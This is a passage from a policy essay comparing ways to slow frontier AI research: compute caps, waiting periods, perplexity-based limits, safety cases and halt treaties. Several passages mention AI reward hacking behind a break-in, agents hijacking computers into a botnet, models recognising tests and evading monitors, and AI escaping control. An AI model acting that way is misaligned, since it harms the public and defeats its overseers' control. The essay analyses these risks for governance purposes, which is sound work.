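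A second rule would set minimum shares, for example 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research. That would leave at most 5 percent for everything else, a much tighter limit than the 15 percent cap. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Auditors could then avoid deciding what counts as safety research, because a company would have little reason to use that share to develop valuable secrets if its rivals could read the results. The government would also measure how capable the best models were and adjust the shares accordingly.

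Instead of meeting minimum shares, companies could use only models at least, say, nine months old for AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) later judged caps about as good as such delays or slightly better, and said they would ideally combine the two.

The last rule is a ceiling on risk, such as less than 1 percent existential risk a month, as estimated by outside assessors. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best system if it is well run. A company could meet the ceiling by switching to a safer algorithm that was ten times less efficient, but that switch would not help it meet a compute cap. However, the estimates are subjective, and Lifland and colleagues worry about how an incompetent or malicious government might use them. The example ceiling is also less strict than it sounds, since a risk of 1 percent every month adds up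 to more than 11 percent over a year.

The ozone treaty's expert panels estimate harm, and the parties use those estimates to set limits in tonnes rather than limits on harm itself. This leaves much less to argue about when somebody checks compliance. That is a good reason to start by capping compute, even for those who would prefer to regulate risk.

A milder proposal would increase the share of compute devoted to safety as AI becomes more capable. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) calls for companies to devote a quarter of their compute to safety by the time AI scores 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and to devote more after that. GPT-6 Astra scores 169, and ptd cites an estimate that AI better than top experts would score about 210.

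ptd takes the figure of a quarter from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital costs. For the threshold, ptd compares the $700 billion in damage from Chernobyl with the $3–6 billion from a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and assumes that danger doubles every five points. On those figures, AI could do damage on the scale of Chernobyl at roughly 203 to 208 points. The argument is thin, because we can't infer much from a nuclear plant's safety costs about how much research it takes to control an AI system. ptd more or less admits this, calling the demand "obviously, not enough" and defending it mainly as a precedent that companies might accept.

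These plans also differ in when the limit applies. Lifland distinguishes unconditional pacing, such as a 10 percent cap that applies throughout, from conditional pacing, which starts only when a risk or capability passes some threshold. IFP favors conditional pacing. If automated research crossed a risk threshold, resources would move to serving customers, building applications or making the automation safer. The ozone schedules were unconditional, so a chemical company could tell that the next cut applied without waiting for a new measurement, although the parties could change the date.

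### An ozone-style schedule for compute

None of these plans has a schedule like the one for CFCs, with cuts in steps from a past baseline. Larsen and Dean's cap is a single percentage of whatever compute a company has at the time. The table shows what the missing parts might look like, using a made-up example that no one has proposed.

| Ozone treaty | Possible counterpart for AI research |
|---|---|
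| Production and consumption of listed chemicals | Chip-hours that a developer spends on capabilities research, on its own or rented machines |
| Ozone-depletion weights | Conversion of different chips into one unit |
| 1986 baseline | The developer's capabilities research in 2026 |
| Cuts in steps | 75, 50 and then 25 percent of the baseline |
| Essential-use exemptions | Permits with an end date, for example to train a model that defends critical software |
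| Uses outside the definitions, such as feedstock | Serving customers, misuse monitoring and safety research |
| Meetings of the parties, with advice from expert panels | A regulator or a group of states, with advice from evaluators who measure capabilities |

Larsen and Dean already have something like the ozone weights. They convert all chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent of one Nvidia H100, because a newer chip does more work in an hour than an older one.

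The proposed cap excludes safety research by definition, just as the treaty's definition of production excludes feedstock, so nobody has to apply for an exemption. Which research the cap limits then depends on where the definition draws the line between safety and capabilities research.

The treaty's system of trading production allowances is a poor fit for AI. The June essay rejects a similar market in compute because the same number of operations can lead to far more harm when used for frontier research than when used by a startup.

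The end point may also differ. The parties to the ozone treaty wanted to eliminate CFCs permanently. The essay favors caps that rise over time, at a rate governments can change, so that capabilities grow slowly while society prepares and less of an overhang builds up. Such caps would fall only relative to the computing power companies would otherwise have used.

### Share caps and fixed caps

Whether a cap falls depends on what it is a percentage of. An imaginary firm has 100 units of compute, uses 64 of them for capabilities research, and triples its total every year. The table compares a cap of 15 percent of current compute with the stepped cap sketched above, which limits the firm to a falling percentage of its original 64 units.

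| Year | Total compute | Research without a cap | Share cap | Stepped cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 64 | 15 | 64 |
| 1 | 300 | 192 | 45 | 48 |
| 2 | 900 | 576 | 135 | 32 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,728 | 405 | 16 |

The firm's research compute is lowest on the first day of the share cap, when it drops from 64 units to 15. It triples every year with or without the cap, so it returns to 64 units after about 16 months and is more than twice that after two years. The cap only keeps the firm about 16 months behind where it would have been.

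The stepped cap requires no cut at first, and after one year it still allows slightly more than the share cap. But by the second year, the firm may use only 32 units when it would otherwise have used 576. A cap on tonnes also does not rise with growth, so a country whose economy doubled after 1986 did not get a larger allowance of CFCs. Just to hold research at 64 units with a share cap, a regulator would have to cut the percentage by two-thirds every year, from 64 percent to about 21, then 7, then 2.4.

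The share cap also gives the firm a reason to buy more chips, because every 100 units it adds let it use 15 more for research. Under the stepped cap, extra chips can serve customers or support safety work but do not raise the research limit.

There are still good reasons to begin with a share. A share cap needs no baseline, so it can apply to a new company with no history, and nobody can enlarge their allowance by racing before the baseline year ends. With compute tripling annually, moving the baseline from 2026 to 2027 would triple everyone's allowance. Developing countries' late HFC baselines created a smaller version of the same problem. A share cap also cuts much more on the first day, which matters if the dangerous period is one year away rather than ten.

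Better algorithms loosen both kinds of cap. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts algorithmic progress at about 3.5 times a year, meaning that one unit of compute achieves as much as 3.5 units did a year earlier. If that pace continued, the 16 units the imaginary firm could use in the third year of the stepped cap would equal about 690 original units, more than ten times what it started with. The 405 units under the share cap would equal over 17,000. To hold research at its original strength, the stepped cap would have to fall to 18 units after one year and 1.5 after three.

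These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because a cap on research should also slow the discovery of better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* presents a model in which halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. That can be true only if algorithms improve more slowly when compute grows more slowly. But if agents can find large improvements with few experiments, a cap will lose its effect much faster.

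A compute cap would need regular tightening just to stay equally strict, a problem the ozone negotiators did not face. A tonne of CFC-12 does the same damage whatever year a factory makes it, so halving production halved the eventual harm.

### Who should give up the compute

Larsen and Dean would take compute from capabilities research and give most of it to customers. Gan asks the narrower question of whether a company doing more safety research should take the compute for it from capabilities research or from customers. It is not obvious that it should come from capabilities research.

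Gan starts with a company that uses 50 percent of its compute for capabilities research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. At full speed, developing AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months, with a 75 percent chance that people lose control of AI. Gan takes those two numbers from an AI Futures Project example and does not present them as forecasts. A regulator tries to lower the risk without reducing the services customers would have received during this development by more than 11.5 percent or delaying any milestone by more than 12 months.

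Slower capabilities research lowers risk by giving safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but raises it by keeping the world at each level longer, which leaves more time for something to go wrong. In the baseline case the first effect is larger, and moving a unit of compute to safety research from capabilities research removes 25 percent more risk than moving a unit from customers. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, the second effect would be larger, and taking the compute from customers would remove more risk.

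A delay also hurts customers, because better models reach them later. When the climb ends, the company could serve them with the compute it had needed for capabilities research, so a delay makes them wait longer for that too. If customers could use more than 63.5 percent of all compute at that point, Gan finds that taking the safety compute from them now does less harm than taking it from capabilities research. Below that level, capabilities research should contribute too.

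| Policy in Gan's model | Capabilities research | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% | none |
| Customers pay, fixed shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% | none |
| Research also pays, fixed shares, if customers cannot use more than 45% | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% | 1.2 months |
| Customers pay, more safety research early | 50% | over a third, falling to 5% | the rest | 51% | none |

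With the best timing, letting the regulator also cut capabilities research lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes without slowing capabilities, which seems to weaken the case for a cap, but this result depends heavily on the starting shares of compute and on the limit on customers' losses. If capabilities research starts with more than 64 percent of compute, taking compute from it loses so little time that it becomes the better source, however much customers could use later. Larsen and Dean's example company starts right at that threshold.

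Real companies fall on both sides. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI spent about three-quarters of its compute budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic's stock market filing implies that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, though that figure includes serving free users and internal use. If the regulator is allowed to take more computing power from customers, the answer also shifts toward capabilities research, because each further cut to a shrinking customer share costs more.

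Gan's model leaves out rival companies' reactions and governments' use of a delay to negotiate, so it does not measure the main benefit Larsen and Dean expect from their year of delay. It is more useful for deciding whether to fix shares in advance. Gan tested 13 versions of how safety research might work. In the ten where safety research did not also advance capabilities, a fixed rule chosen beforehand came within 0.15 percentage points of the best fixed rule chosen with full knowledge. In the other three, the gap reached 5.9 points if customers could use all the compute freed at the end of the climb.

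The timing result contradicts ptd's rising safety share. Gan's best schedule starts with more than a third of compute in safety research and drops to the 5 percent minimum halfway up the climb. Knowledge gained early protects against all later danger, and customers lose less when compute is taken from them early because the models are still weaker. The order could reverse if stronger models made safety research much more productive, but in Gan's model its productivity would have to more than triple over the climb. People who expect AI to do most of the safety research itself may well expect an increase that large.

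## The case for waiting periods and limits tied to safety progress

A compute cap limits how much research a company can do, however capable its models are. Leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed rules about the models instead. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a delay before anyone may use a new model to build later ones. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wants companies to agree on a limit to models' abilities that none will exceed until people have better ways to understand and monitor AI.

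### Why Amodei wants to slow down but not stop

In 2023 Amodei saw little point in a pause because nobody knew how to use the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently on their own, let alone deceive people or attack computers, so experiments on them would have revealed little about the dangers of later models. Current models do these things, and researchers can study why. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that even a year or two more before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent the time on alignment.

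Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and then the break-in at Hugging Face happened. He fears, but does not predict, that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaves no better could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

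Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are too large to give up, and that careful companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His argument depends mostly on the safety claim, since the benefits would not arrive if it were false. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this claim more than he argues for it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown.

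### Three steps and five principles

Amodei's September plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order. In the first, each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments because some forms of coordination between rivals are legally difficult. In the third, democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can check compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and has since begun working with evaluators.

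In November Amodei added an outline for legislation with five principles:

- Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and they publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organizations that they license, test the models.
- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
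- The government paces the frontier as a whole.

For the last of these, Lifland says Amodei puts more hope in blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" than in compute caps. The government could block a company's internal training and use of a model as well as its sale, but would have to follow a defined procedure so that its decisions were not arbitrary or secret. A federal law like this would mostly set a minimum. Mowshowitz notes with approval that Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas and does not want companies to escape liability merely by complying.

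### How the waiting period works

Amodei, too, treats recursive self-improvement as a range, from AI that helps filter data to models that build their successors with nobody intervening or understanding what they are doing. He thinks no company should go as far as the second, and he proposes a waiting period as a way to draw the line somewhere between the two.

For perhaps 60 to 90 days, nobody could use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The rule as worded restricts only this use, so a company could still sell the model or do safety research with it in the meantime.

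Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. The comparison fits in at least one way, because a waiting period, unlike a compute cap, limits how many times a year one model can help build the next, however fast the models become. If every model has to wait 60 days before it can help build its successor, this can happen at most six times a year. A 90-day wait allows four times, and a 14-day wait allows 26.

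A company could try to get around the word "significantly" by producing a string of models, each only slightly better than the last. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the wait apply as soon as any saved copy of a model is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so a series of small improvements would eventually trigger it. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact copy, and could use that copy only for safety testing until the period ends.

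The wait in annawang's design might rise from 10 days to 90 as models get stronger, because testers need longer to find some of the problems in stronger models, such as those that appear only when many agents work together. Training would continue during the wait, because stopping it would give developers a reason to submit fewer copies for testing and would let unused improvements in algorithms pile up. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named copy early to deal with a specific incident, and the body that sets the rules would then confirm or revoke the permission. The ozone treaty's procedure for emergency uses of methyl bromide also leaves the full review until later.

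Anthropic has started with much less than Amodei wants the law to require. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Amodei hopes that rivals will copy steps like these, which he calls a "race to the top". He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

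### How much delay a wait would buy

Lifland has estimated how long a waiting period would delay two milestones, AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. The table gives the median estimates. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence.

| Rule | AI research automated | White-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
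|---|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |

Lifland assumes the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which is generous, since Amodei's wording covers only significant ones. The 14-day figures assume the company continues the practice throughout the takeoff. All the medians come from wide distributions. Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, so the two sets of figures are not independent.

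The delays are short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose a company's present model makes research three times as fast as people could manage alone, and the new one would make it four times as fast. During a 60-day wait the company gets through 180 days' worth of unaided research instead of 240. With the new model, it makes up the missing 60 days' worth in 15 days. The wait has cost it 15 days. In general,

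days lost = length of the wait × (1 − old speed / new speed)

If the new model makes research only 10 percent faster than the old one, a 60-day wait delays research by between five and six days. If it doubles the speed, the delay is 30 days. The rule therefore slows research only a little while progress is gradual, but much more if progress comes in leaps. These delays add up over successive models, and each late model also delays those it would have helped to build, so the total can exceed 60 days.

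Gould and Bostock point out that the total is still far short of the year or two Amodei hopes for. In their results, each of the first 14 days of waiting added about 2.6 days of delay, and each of the next 46 added about 1.9. If the added delay per day fell no further, a wait of about six months would delay superintelligence by a year. The agency's power to lengthen the wait therefore matters more than its initial length. In August, Lifland and colleagues had used nine months as their example.

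Postponing a pretraining run does even less. Lifland's median estimate is that Anthropic's six-week delay put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The company's other research continues during the delay, and its researchers can apply what they learn to the later run.

These figures leave out what testers might find during the wait. A mandatory period in which a model can only be tested would give warnings like the one about the message board at OpenAI more time to reach the people in charge, even if it barely delayed stronger AI.

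### Waiting periods compared with caps

Larsen and Dean expect their 15 percent compute cap to delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. That is two to three times as long as Lifland's estimate for the 60- to 90-day wait, though the two estimates use somewhat different end points. One reason the cap causes a longer delay is that a wait doesn't reduce a company's compute. If the older model does three-quarters as much work as the new one would, research would run at about 85 percent of full speed under Greenblatt's formula for software progress. The cap would reduce it to about half. Tadepalli favors rules that restrict research compute for similar reasons.

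More chips and better algorithms weaken a share cap, but they cannot shorten a 60-day wait. elifland and romeo would combine the two because they expect the cap to bring an immediate slowdown and the wait to bring long-term and structural benefits. They also consider a stricter rule, a freeze, which would forbid using any model above a fixed level of capability for AI research. Companies could keep training stronger models but could not use them to develop the next ones until the regulator raised the level.

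Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, prefers blocking the internal use of models to moving compute, mainly as part of a system of risk assessments. elifland and romeo think the two options are close enough that people should push for whichever is much easier to get. The waiting period has an advantage there because a leading company has already adopted a short one. The compute logs that Larsen and Dean propose would also record which model each job used, so auditors could check both rules from the same data.

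### Pachocki's limit on perplexity

A waiting period allows models to become as capable as their developers can make them. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes a way to limit the capability itself. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives a probability to each possible next token. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss:

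log-perplexity = average of −log(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

A lower loss is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. Pachocki argues that intelligence comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, an enormous amount of text, and that most methods in modern AI only harness it. If that is right, a falling loss signals new abilities before anyone knows what they will be.

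OpenAI published its own values for the first time, even though this shows competitors where it stands. It measures them on its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The table lists the values from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) alongside the typical probability of the correct token, calculated from them assuming the usual natural logarithms.

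| Stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Window in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | about 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Large changes in ability came with these seemingly small steps. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation. Later models reached expert level in cybersecurity and then began to solve open problems in mathematics. The decline also became much steeper in 2026.

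Pachocki does not know what will appear in the next window, but he expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well there, and models to recognize more often when they are being tested. He therefore proposes that companies commit to common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and stay within them until the ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before answering and look for signs of bad intentions. A first limit would lead to further ones, each with its own condition, according to the passage reproduced in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

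OpenAI's chief scientist names neither a first limit nor a starting date in his essay, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Several people at OpenAI quickly said that the company was not making a specific proposal, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the essay the most important thing the company had published in a while.

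Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute as the quantity to limit, which is that better algorithms don't loosen the cap. A model with a loss of 0.70 would be treated the same however few chips its developer needed. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee, Tenobrus, who makes this argument. Tenobrus is unsure that perplexity is exactly the right measure but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to explain a large part of the recent acceleration.

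### Kaplan's reply

On December 4 Anthropic's chief science officer responded with the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes OpenAI's disclosure and calls the loss an excellent research tool, but finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The most serious problem is that the loss measures only pretraining, so it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) gives figures from Kaplan's article that show how much it can leave out. AECI is an index of general capability, and higher scores are better.

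| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but is less capable than o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained heavily to reason. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger o3.

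Such a limit would also push companies to shift effort toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. The worry is reasonable, since reward hacking comes from this kind of training, and OpenAI largely blamed reward hacking for the Hugging Face break-in. The ozone treaty's parties faced a similar problem when the limits on CFCs led manufacturers to switch to HFCs.

The remaining drawback is that developers can shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, suspects that a company could easily raise its model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thinks most other plausible measures are even easier to game.

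The published scores also aren't directly comparable, because each company measures the loss on its own code. Only the slopes of the curves can be compared. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one company's software splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,250, their average losses are 1.0 and 0.8. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple common limit would make Anthropic's models look much closer to the limit than they are. Companies could solve these problems fairly easily by using the same test text and averaging over characters instead of tokens, but they have no similarly easy way to include reinforcement learning.

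Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data on these with OpenAI and others. The speedup is the closest of the three to what pacing is meant to control, but it is hard to measure, and METR's estimate of it for Anthropic was very uncertain.

### Limits that depend on safety cases

Both Amodei's capability thresholds and Pachocki's milestone need somebody to judge when safety work has caught up. One common way to do this is with a safety case, which is an evidence-backed argument that a model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. If outside auditors are not convinced, the company has to stop until it has dealt with their concerns. Westover, in the AI Futures Project's 2026 article *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, opposes this approach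 for two main reasons.

Blocking dangerous models does not address every danger, and it may come too late. A company with poor security could have its new algorithms stolen even if it never used them to build a dangerous model. Westover compares the approach to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The brakes may be weaker than expected, even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is. The comparison fits best where AI does much of the research, because a company may then go from safe to dangerous models faster than an auditor can reach a decision.

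Westover's other reason is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to make judgments with no principled basis, under heavy pressure to let development continue. Companies would probably go on much as before, but with the auditors' approval. Legislators would also find it hard to specify what makes a good safety case. A compute cap would avoid most of these problems.

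The best answer is that regulators have to judge risk whichever rule they choose. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes the ability to restrain AI development from the ability to track and forecast its risks, and defines restraint as something to use when safety requires it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. A government with a compute cap still has to decide whether 15 percent is low enough and when to raise it. If nobody can assess a safety case, nobody can make those decisions well either. Lifland partly agrees, and supports giving government the power to block models despite its "many huge problems" because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

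Tying a limit to safety progress also gives companies a reason to make that progress. A developer that wants to pass Pachocki's limit has to help produce better monitoring, whereas a developer under a compute cap gains no extra research compute by making its models safer. If no company can yet make a convincing case, a regulator that puts the burden of proof on applicants should refuse them all, which would make the rule stricter than most caps. The ozone treaty's parties put that burden on governments that wanted essential-use exemptions. They could enforce it partly because engineers knew how to test a substitute for a CFC, but AI auditors have no comparable test for alignment.

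Much therefore depends on whether the regulator would refuse a company with billions of dollars at stake. Westover expects that it would not, and under present conditions this seems the safer assumption. That is a good reason to put a cap or a fixed wait in force first, and to let safety cases only tighten the limits until the science of judging such cases improves.

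## The objections that gradual limits are too weak or do more harm than good

Compute caps, waiting periods and limits tied to safety progress all let AI development continue, but more slowly. Some researchers object that a slower company still ends up building AI that nobody can control, so governments must stop development before they discuss any schedule. By contrast, David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, thinks such limits would expand over time, protect the largest companies and hold back useful technology. He also sees little evidence of the danger they are meant to prevent.

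### A draft treaty to halt development

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people can build it safely. Its rules depend on the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

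| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 | Banned |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring, using only methods on an approved list |
| Fewer than 10^22 | No restriction |

The upper limit is low. In a 2026 conference version of the paper, Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations as the limit allows. Companies could keep using existing models but not train new ones on that scale.

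Nobody could keep computing power worth more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and together perform at most 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second. A cheater who stayed just under the chip limit would therefore need

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years,

to reach the banned level, even with every chip running at full speed.

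Limits on training would not last without limits on research, because better algorithms would weaken them just as they would weaken a compute cap. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a training run of 10^24 operations would in five years achieve what takes 2.4 × 10^26 today. A single advance can also bring a large gain. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the required operations by a factor of about seven.

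The draft treaty therefore restricts research too. *Article VIII* of a sister draft, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists the restricted subjects:

- methods that make frontier models more capable, or cheaper to develop and run
- training that is spread over many sites or suited to consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
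- faster or more efficient chip designs

An international agency would divide this research into controlled work, which it would monitor, and banned work, which no country could fund, teach or publish. Specialized AI, such as software for self-driving cars, would remain legal.

The halt has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems, experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, controls on misuse and the spread of AI are strong, and a cautious development project exists under worldwide monitoring. They think a five-year halt might substantially reduce the risk but might not be enough.

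Even this plan would take effect in stages. Scher and colleagues admit that no government is ready for it, so they would begin with transparency and confidence-building and add restrictions as political support grew. They differ from supporters of a compute cap mainly over where the stages should lead and what has to happen before anyone loosens the rules.

Events since 2025 have also weakened the draft. Scher and colleagues wanted to halt training before AI could do much of the work of AI research, because after that point governments would also have to control how people use existing models. By mid-2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code. A ban on large training runs would now leave capable research agents in place, and inspectors enforcing the research ban would need to know what those agents were working on, which is more invasive than the draft was meant to require.

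Others want governments to act immediately without specifying a full treaty. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) speaks for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter. He wants countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement at once, "until the research to make it safe has been done". This limit would restrict one use of AI rather than all large training runs. Meanwhile, governments would pay for hardware that could verify a later agreement between the United States and China. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) calls for a prohibition on superintelligence now rather than after "another warning shot".

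### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, which also published the proposal for a 15 percent compute cap, takes a position between a halt and a cap. Its *AI 2040* is a fictional history of the years to 2040 in which governments follow the group's recommendations, and the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Six people wrote *AI 2040*, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

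In an interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo described five options for an American president, from fastest to slowest:

| Plan | Policy |
|---|---|
| D | Race as fast as possible |
| C | Slow down by a few months for safety while staying ahead of China |
| B | Do the same, but also slow China down, by anything from export controls to sabotage |
| A | Make a verifiable deal with China and proceed cautiously |
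| S | Shut development down |

Under Plan A, all new AI research and training happens in data centers open to inspectors from several countries, and the results are public. Data centers that only serve customers stay private. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains that both countries raise a shared ceiling on capability together. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the best human experts, and use those AIs, under heavy guard, to work on alignment before going further.

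Alexander also explains why the plan does not shut everything down. A deal may collapse, as the nuclear agreement with Iran did after barely two years. Each side may hide some chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of them, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms would eventually let a small laboratory train dangerous AI. If one of these things happens during a halt meant to last until AI is perfectly safe, the race could start again.

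Kokotajlo may regret that almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic rules should come first, partly because they would make a deal more likely. If he is right, a national compute cap could be a step toward Plan A.

### Cumulative harm and threshold harm

The case for stopping first depends on a difference between ozone loss and loss of control. Damage to the ozone layer grew with total emissions, so a country that halved its emissions did roughly half as much damage, even if no other country acted. A weak first step was therefore worth taking even if no stronger one followed.

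Loss of control may work differently. If AI becomes able to escape human control at some level of capability, and nobody knows how to make it safe at that level, halving a company's research might only delay the catastrophe from 2028 to 2029. Everyone would gain a year, but the catastrophe would be just as large.

But a delay can still reduce the chance of catastrophe if people use it to prepare. Imagine that AI will reach the dangerous level in three years, and that each year of safety work has a fixed chance of producing adequate safeguards if earlier work has not. The probability of arriving without them is

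(1 − yearly chance of success)^(years available)

| Yearly chance of success | No delay | One-year delay | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 66% | 25% |
| 1% | 97% | 96% | 88% |

These chances are invented, but they show why people who agree about the threshold can disagree about the policy. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly difficult can expect a worthwhile benefit from one year. Someone who thinks it is extremely difficult, as Scher and colleagues do, will expect almost no benefit from a year and not much from ten, and will want a halt that lasts until the problem is solved.

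Time also helps with work other than alignment. Alexander says the technology for monitoring data centers under Plan A would take one or two years to prepare. A one-year delay could therefore determine whether a verifiable agreement is possible before the dangerous period begins. Governments also need time to hire inspectors, pass laws and negotiate.

A delay does much less good if the necessary safety research can be done only on the stronger models it postpones, because it then holds back safety work as much as capabilities, and the gap between them stays the same. A delay also does little good if the most careful developers slow down while others, in China or elsewhere, catch up.

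A delay can make things worse if it ends suddenly. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much compute makes AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it ten times as fast. If a deal held while the world's compute grew a hundredfold and then broke down, a climb to superintelligence that would have taken a year could take about five weeks. As a drastic safeguard, Plan A would have the countries destroy the data centers built since the deal began. A compute cap that moves chips to customers allows the same buildup but has no such safeguard.

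The threshold argument is therefore a good objection to any limit that ends on a fixed date, including a halt. It is a weaker objection to slow progress under a ceiling that rises only when safety work justifies it, as long as the ceiling is below the threshold. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict where the threshold is, so even a cautious ceiling might be too high. Their 10^24 limit is also a guess, though it is much lower than such a ceiling.

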